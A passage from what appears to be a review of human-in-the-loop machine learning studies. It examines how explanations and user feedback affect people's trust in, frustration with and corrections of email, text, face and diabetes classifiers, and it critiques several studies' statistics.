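About half of the students' roughly 500 remarks criticised the program or proposed a change. The researchers counted 331 suggestions in them:

| Suggestion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | File messages with "changes" and "policy" under company news |
| Change a word's weight | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Treat typing errors as a sign of personal mail |
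| Combine words | 5% | Recognise a first and last name together |
| Use relations | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other, mostly changes to the learning method | 16% | Drop the default rule |

EluciDebug lets users choose words and change their weights, which covers about two-thirds of these suggestions. But a suggestion may also depend on knowledge the program lacks. One student wanted a message under company news because the chairman had sent it, but the classifier had no information about who the chairman was. In Možina's studies, an engineer could have added that fact as a new attribute, but Alice has no engineer to add it to her mail program.

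Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the learning methods of the time could use 27% of the suggestions without major changes. These suggestions were about words, weights or combinations, and relied only on knowledge of English that a program could get from dictionaries or large text collections. Another 24% were similar but relied on common sense. Using the remaining half would need further research. The estimate is nearly 20 years old, and systems such as INTERVAL now get some of this background knowledge from language models, though a language model wouldn't necessarily have information about who works at a particular company.

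The explanations also influenced what people suggested. Lists of words prompted 69% of the suggestions about weights, and similar emails prompted 63% of those about combinations. The students disagreed with the program on 28% of the emails. Judged by the employee's own filing, they were right in most of these disagreements (22% of all emails) and wrong in the rest (6%).

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) collected comments on a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve Mechanical Turk workers saw a bar chart of the five features that had most influenced each prediction. They left 258 comments, but 45% had too little information to use, often because they only expressed agreement or disagreement.

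Of the 142 usable comments, 81 were about the size of a weight, such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Another 28 were requests to remove a feature, add one or reverse a feature's effect. Twelve compared several features, and ten were about how features work together, for example that working hours matter less in farming. The rest were about the model's overall logic or changes in its explanations.

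People usually commented on one feature at a time, and only one person mentioned a feature that was missing from the chart. Some returned to the same feature in case after case, as if nudging its weight towards a value they had in mind. Ghai and colleagues describe this kind of feedback as incremental, incomplete and imprecise.

Few interfaces suit such feedback. CAIPI lets users mark an input as irrelevant, but most of the usable comments asked for a feature to count somewhat more or less. EluciDebug's bars allow for degrees, but Alice has to choose an exact height, so she needs to see the effect at once and adjust the bar. Incomplete feedback is also easy to misread. If Alice objects to one bar out of five, she may have picked the one that bothered her most without approving of the other four.

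### The effects of being asked

Giving feedback can also change what people think of a model. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) studied this in two experiments in *No Explainability without Accountability*. Each experiment had 180 Mechanical Turk workers, and the analysis included 178 from the first and all 180 from the second. Participants imagined sorting their boss's emails about hockey and baseball and decided whether a naive Bayes classifier would be worth using. The classifier was 76.5% accurate in the first experiment and 94.4% accurate in the second.

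Each participant reviewed 20 emails with the classifier's predictions. Half also saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third named three useful words per email and the sport they indicated. Each of the six groups had about 30 people.

The classifier did not learn from participants' feedback during the sessions. The researchers told participants that it would learn from their feedback after the twentieth email, but they applied the feedback only after the study, to measure its quality. Any differences in opinion therefore came from seeing explanations and being asked for feedback, not from using a better model.

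| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Higher with explanations, lower with either kind of feedback | No clear effect |
| Trust | Lower with explanations, higher with either kind of feedback | Lower for people who named words without seeing the model's than for people who had neither feedback nor explanations |
| Expected improvement | Higher after naming words than after no feedback | Higher after naming words than after labels or no feedback |
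| Accuracy with people's labels added | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy with people's words added | 86.2% | 95.8% |

The weaker classifier's explanations often highlighted words that had little to do with either sport. Of the people who saw them, 81% thought the classifier was not good enough, compared with 26% of those who did not see them. With the stronger classifier, explanations had the opposite effect: 80% of the people who saw them thought it was good enough, compared with 65% of those who did not. People who saw the stronger classifier's explanations also felt that they understood it better.

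Smith-Renner and colleagues found that, with the weaker classifier, explanations raised frustration whether or not people could give feedback, and being able to give feedback lowered it whether or not they saw explanations. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback were the most frustrated, because they had the effect that raised frustration without the one that lowered it. The results do not support the researchers' expectation that explanations would frustrate mainly people who could see a fault but not correct it.

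The researchers recommend that systems never ask for detailed feedback without explaining their predictions. This advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. People who named words without seeing an explanation trusted the stronger classifier less than people who did neither, but the study found no clear difference in trust between the first group and people who did both.

Explanations also did not improve the feedback. When the researchers applied it, the classifiers' accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between feedback from people who had seen explanations and feedback from people who had not. The task may have been too easy for explanations to help. Most people can think of words about hockey without help, and 77% of the words participants gave the weaker classifier were not among its top three. A doctor correcting a model of a rare disease might benefit more from seeing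 what the model relies on.

### Expecting a model to learn

Many participants expected the classifier to improve even if they had given it no feedback. The researchers showed them an email that the weaker classifier had mislabelled and asked how the classifier would label it now. The correct label was expected by 82% of those who had given feedback and 53% of those who had not. One participant who had given none wrote that "it would take what it did wrong, learn from it". Only 13% of those who had given no feedback correctly explained that the classifier had nothing to learn from.

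Such expectations can affect whether people correct a real system. If Alice believes that her mail program learns from its mistakes without her help, she has little reason to correct it. If she has corrected it and nothing seems to change, she may stop, as Kulesza's team warned.

Almost everyone wanted to be able to give feedback. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its importance at an average of 6.4 for the weaker classifier and 6.3 for the stronger one, with no clear difference between groups. But people who want this option may not use it. In Bogani's experiments, about 35% of participants who could change a model's concepts never did.

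### Does correcting mistakes make a model look worse?

People who named words for the weaker classifier trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but rated it lower at telling the two sports apart. Perhaps naming words drew their attention to its mistakes while also giving them hope that it would improve.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) uses three experiments to test whether correcting a system's mistakes lowers people's opinion of it. As in the 2020 experiments, the system never used the feedback. Its accuracy was always 80%.

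In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which the system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some only said whether the result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Half the participants believed the system was learning from them between rounds.

This belief made no measurable difference, but correcting the boxes affected one of the three measures. People who had corrected them had a more negative view of how the system had changed. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly from the other group's, and neither did their estimates of its accuracy, although the accuracy result was borderline (p = 0.050). The paper's abstract still reports lower trust and lower perceived accuracy. An earlier study by the same researchers, from 2020, found both, but the expanded experiment supports only the conclusion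 that correcting boxes made people think the system was getting worse.

The other two experiments used short passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system predicted each passage's subject and showed the five words that most influenced its prediction. Participants either gave no feedback, corrected the subject and rated the words, or did both and also edited the list of words. The second experiment had 144 Mechanical Turk workers, and the third had 94 students, who saw the passages in varying orders. The kind of feedback did not affect participants' trust, their estimates of the system's accuracy or how relevant they found the words in either experiment.

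Over the three rounds, people also came to think that the face detector was getting less accurate and the text classifier more accurate, though neither had changed. Honeycutt's team suggest that correcting a missed face feels like repairing a faulty product, because the miss is plainly a mistake. Editing the list of the five most important words may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking, because people can reasonably disagree about which words belong there.

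This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. The tasks also differed in material, length and how much of the system's reasoning people saw, as the researchers partly acknowledge. A borderline effect with faces and no effect with text is also weak evidence that the effect differs between the two tasks.

The 2026 results therefore qualify those of Smith-Renner's team. Feedback had raised trust in that team's weaker classifier, but it did not raise trust in a text classifier of similar accuracy in 2026. Choosing words made the classifier seem less accurate in 2020 but not in 2026. The finding that people who give detailed feedback expect more improvement still stands, because Honeycutt's team asked how the system had changed, not how it would change. People may think that a system has been getting worse and still expect their corrections to help.

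### Explanations while a model learns

In Ghai's experiment, the model retrained after every label. Twelve people commented on the model's explanations, 12 saw only its predictions and confirmed or rejected them, and 12 labelled cases without seeing predictions. Everyone taught both an early version of the model, which had learned from two examples, and a late version, which had learned from about 200. They taught the two versions in random order and labelled 20 cases for each.

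| | Labels only | Prediction shown | Prediction and explanation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the early model, out of 5 | 3.14 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| Trust in the late model, out of 5 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.99 |
| Accuracy of the early model after 20 labels | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy of the late model after 20 labels | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

The late model was far more accurate than the early one, but only people who saw explanations trusted it more. They trusted the late model about as much as people who only gave labels did, but were rightly more suspicious of the early one. Among people who saw predictions alone, trust fell by more than a point from the early model to the late one. The program always selected the cases with the least certain predictions, so people may have judged the late model by especially hard cases.

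However, the explanations did not lead to a better model. The program learned only from the labels and did not use the comments about weights, so explanations could help only by improving the labels. They seemed to improve the labels of people who had done well in practice rounds. People who had done poorly labelled less accurately with explanations than with predictions alone, and more often agreed with the model when it was wrong. An explanation can therefore persuade someone to accept a wrong prediction if they don't know enough to recognise the mistake. This is a particular risk at the start of training, when the model has had the least training data.

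Explanations lowered satisfaction among people who said they did not enjoy demanding thought, and increased the workload for people with some knowledge of AI, perhaps because they studied the charts more carefully. Each condition had only 12 people, so the subgroups compared were very small.

Participants' ratings of the explanations may be more useful than the explanations' effect on labels. Participants rated explanations higher when the model's prediction was right than when it was wrong. A quick rating could therefore give the model extra information with little effort from the user, although this experiment did not use the ratings for training.

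### Better models without more trust

Trust, satisfaction, understanding and model quality do not necessarily improve together. In Ghai's study, explanations made trust more appropriate without making the model more accurate. Two studies of healthcare workers found nearly the reverse.

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people with healthcare experience, most of them under 30, to improve a model that predicted diabetes. Participants edited the model's training data rather than its weights or rules. They could remove a feature such as blood pressure, set limits on a feature to exclude unusual patients, or have the program automatically correct problems such as outliers. They had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible.

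One group saw explanations of the data, such as how its values were distributed and how many were extreme. Another saw explanations of the model, such as its most important features and a few rules that summarised it. A third group saw both. In the third group, 89% improved the model's accuracy, and the group's final models were significantly more accurate than those of the other groups. This group also reported a higher workload. EluciDebug's users had reported no such increase, but its explanations were much smaller. Trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the three groups.

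It is less clear whether explanations of the data or of the model worked better on their own. The paper reports that 59.25% of the data group and 40% of the model group improved the model. With 25 people in the data group and 27 in the model group, those percentages do not give whole numbers of people. They would fit if the two labels had been swapped, since 16 of 27 is 59.26% and 10 of 25 is 40%. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not significant.

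Dropout may also explain some of the advantage of seeing both kinds of explanation. The researchers excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for not finishing the tasks or the questionnaire, and the group that saw both explanations ended up smallest, with 18 people. If more people gave up when shown both, those who remained may have been more capable or more motivated than the people in the other groups.

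The accuracy shown on screen also came from the test data, and participants could retrain repeatedly and keep the best version. As with the development scores in Wu's study, some of the improvement may be due to chance and would not carry over to new patients.

Bhattacharya and colleagues interviewed 30 other healthcare workers, and 16 of them found explanations of the model alone insufficient or could not act on them. They already had their own views on which features mattered for diabetes, and a chart of which features mattered in the model did not show them what to change in the data. Others said that seeing the distribution of values made them wonder about odd ones, such as a large number of zeros, which suggested a fault in the records.

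*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) compared editing by hand with choosing from automatic corrections. Each group had 37 healthcare workers, who were given ten minutes. Of those who edited by hand, 84% improved the model, compared with 67% of those who used automatic corrections, but editing by hand took more clicks. A program that suggests edits might reduce that work, since CoExplain's suggestions more than halved editing time. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose combining the two methods but did not test this.

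People also seemed to learn something about the system from editing by hand. Their scores on a test of understanding were significantly higher after the task than before it, while the increase in the automatic group was not significant. But the two increases did not differ significantly, so the study does not establish that people learn more by editing by hand.

Trust hardly changed in either group, and people who achieved higher accuracy did not trust the system noticeably more. Some participants were uneasy about the control they had. One wrote that there was "too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly", and others became sceptical when their own edits made the model worse. In the earlier interviews, a few people had suggested that colleagues approve changes before they take effect. Bhattacharya's team recommend this too, but neither study tested whether a group would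 catch one person's mistakes.
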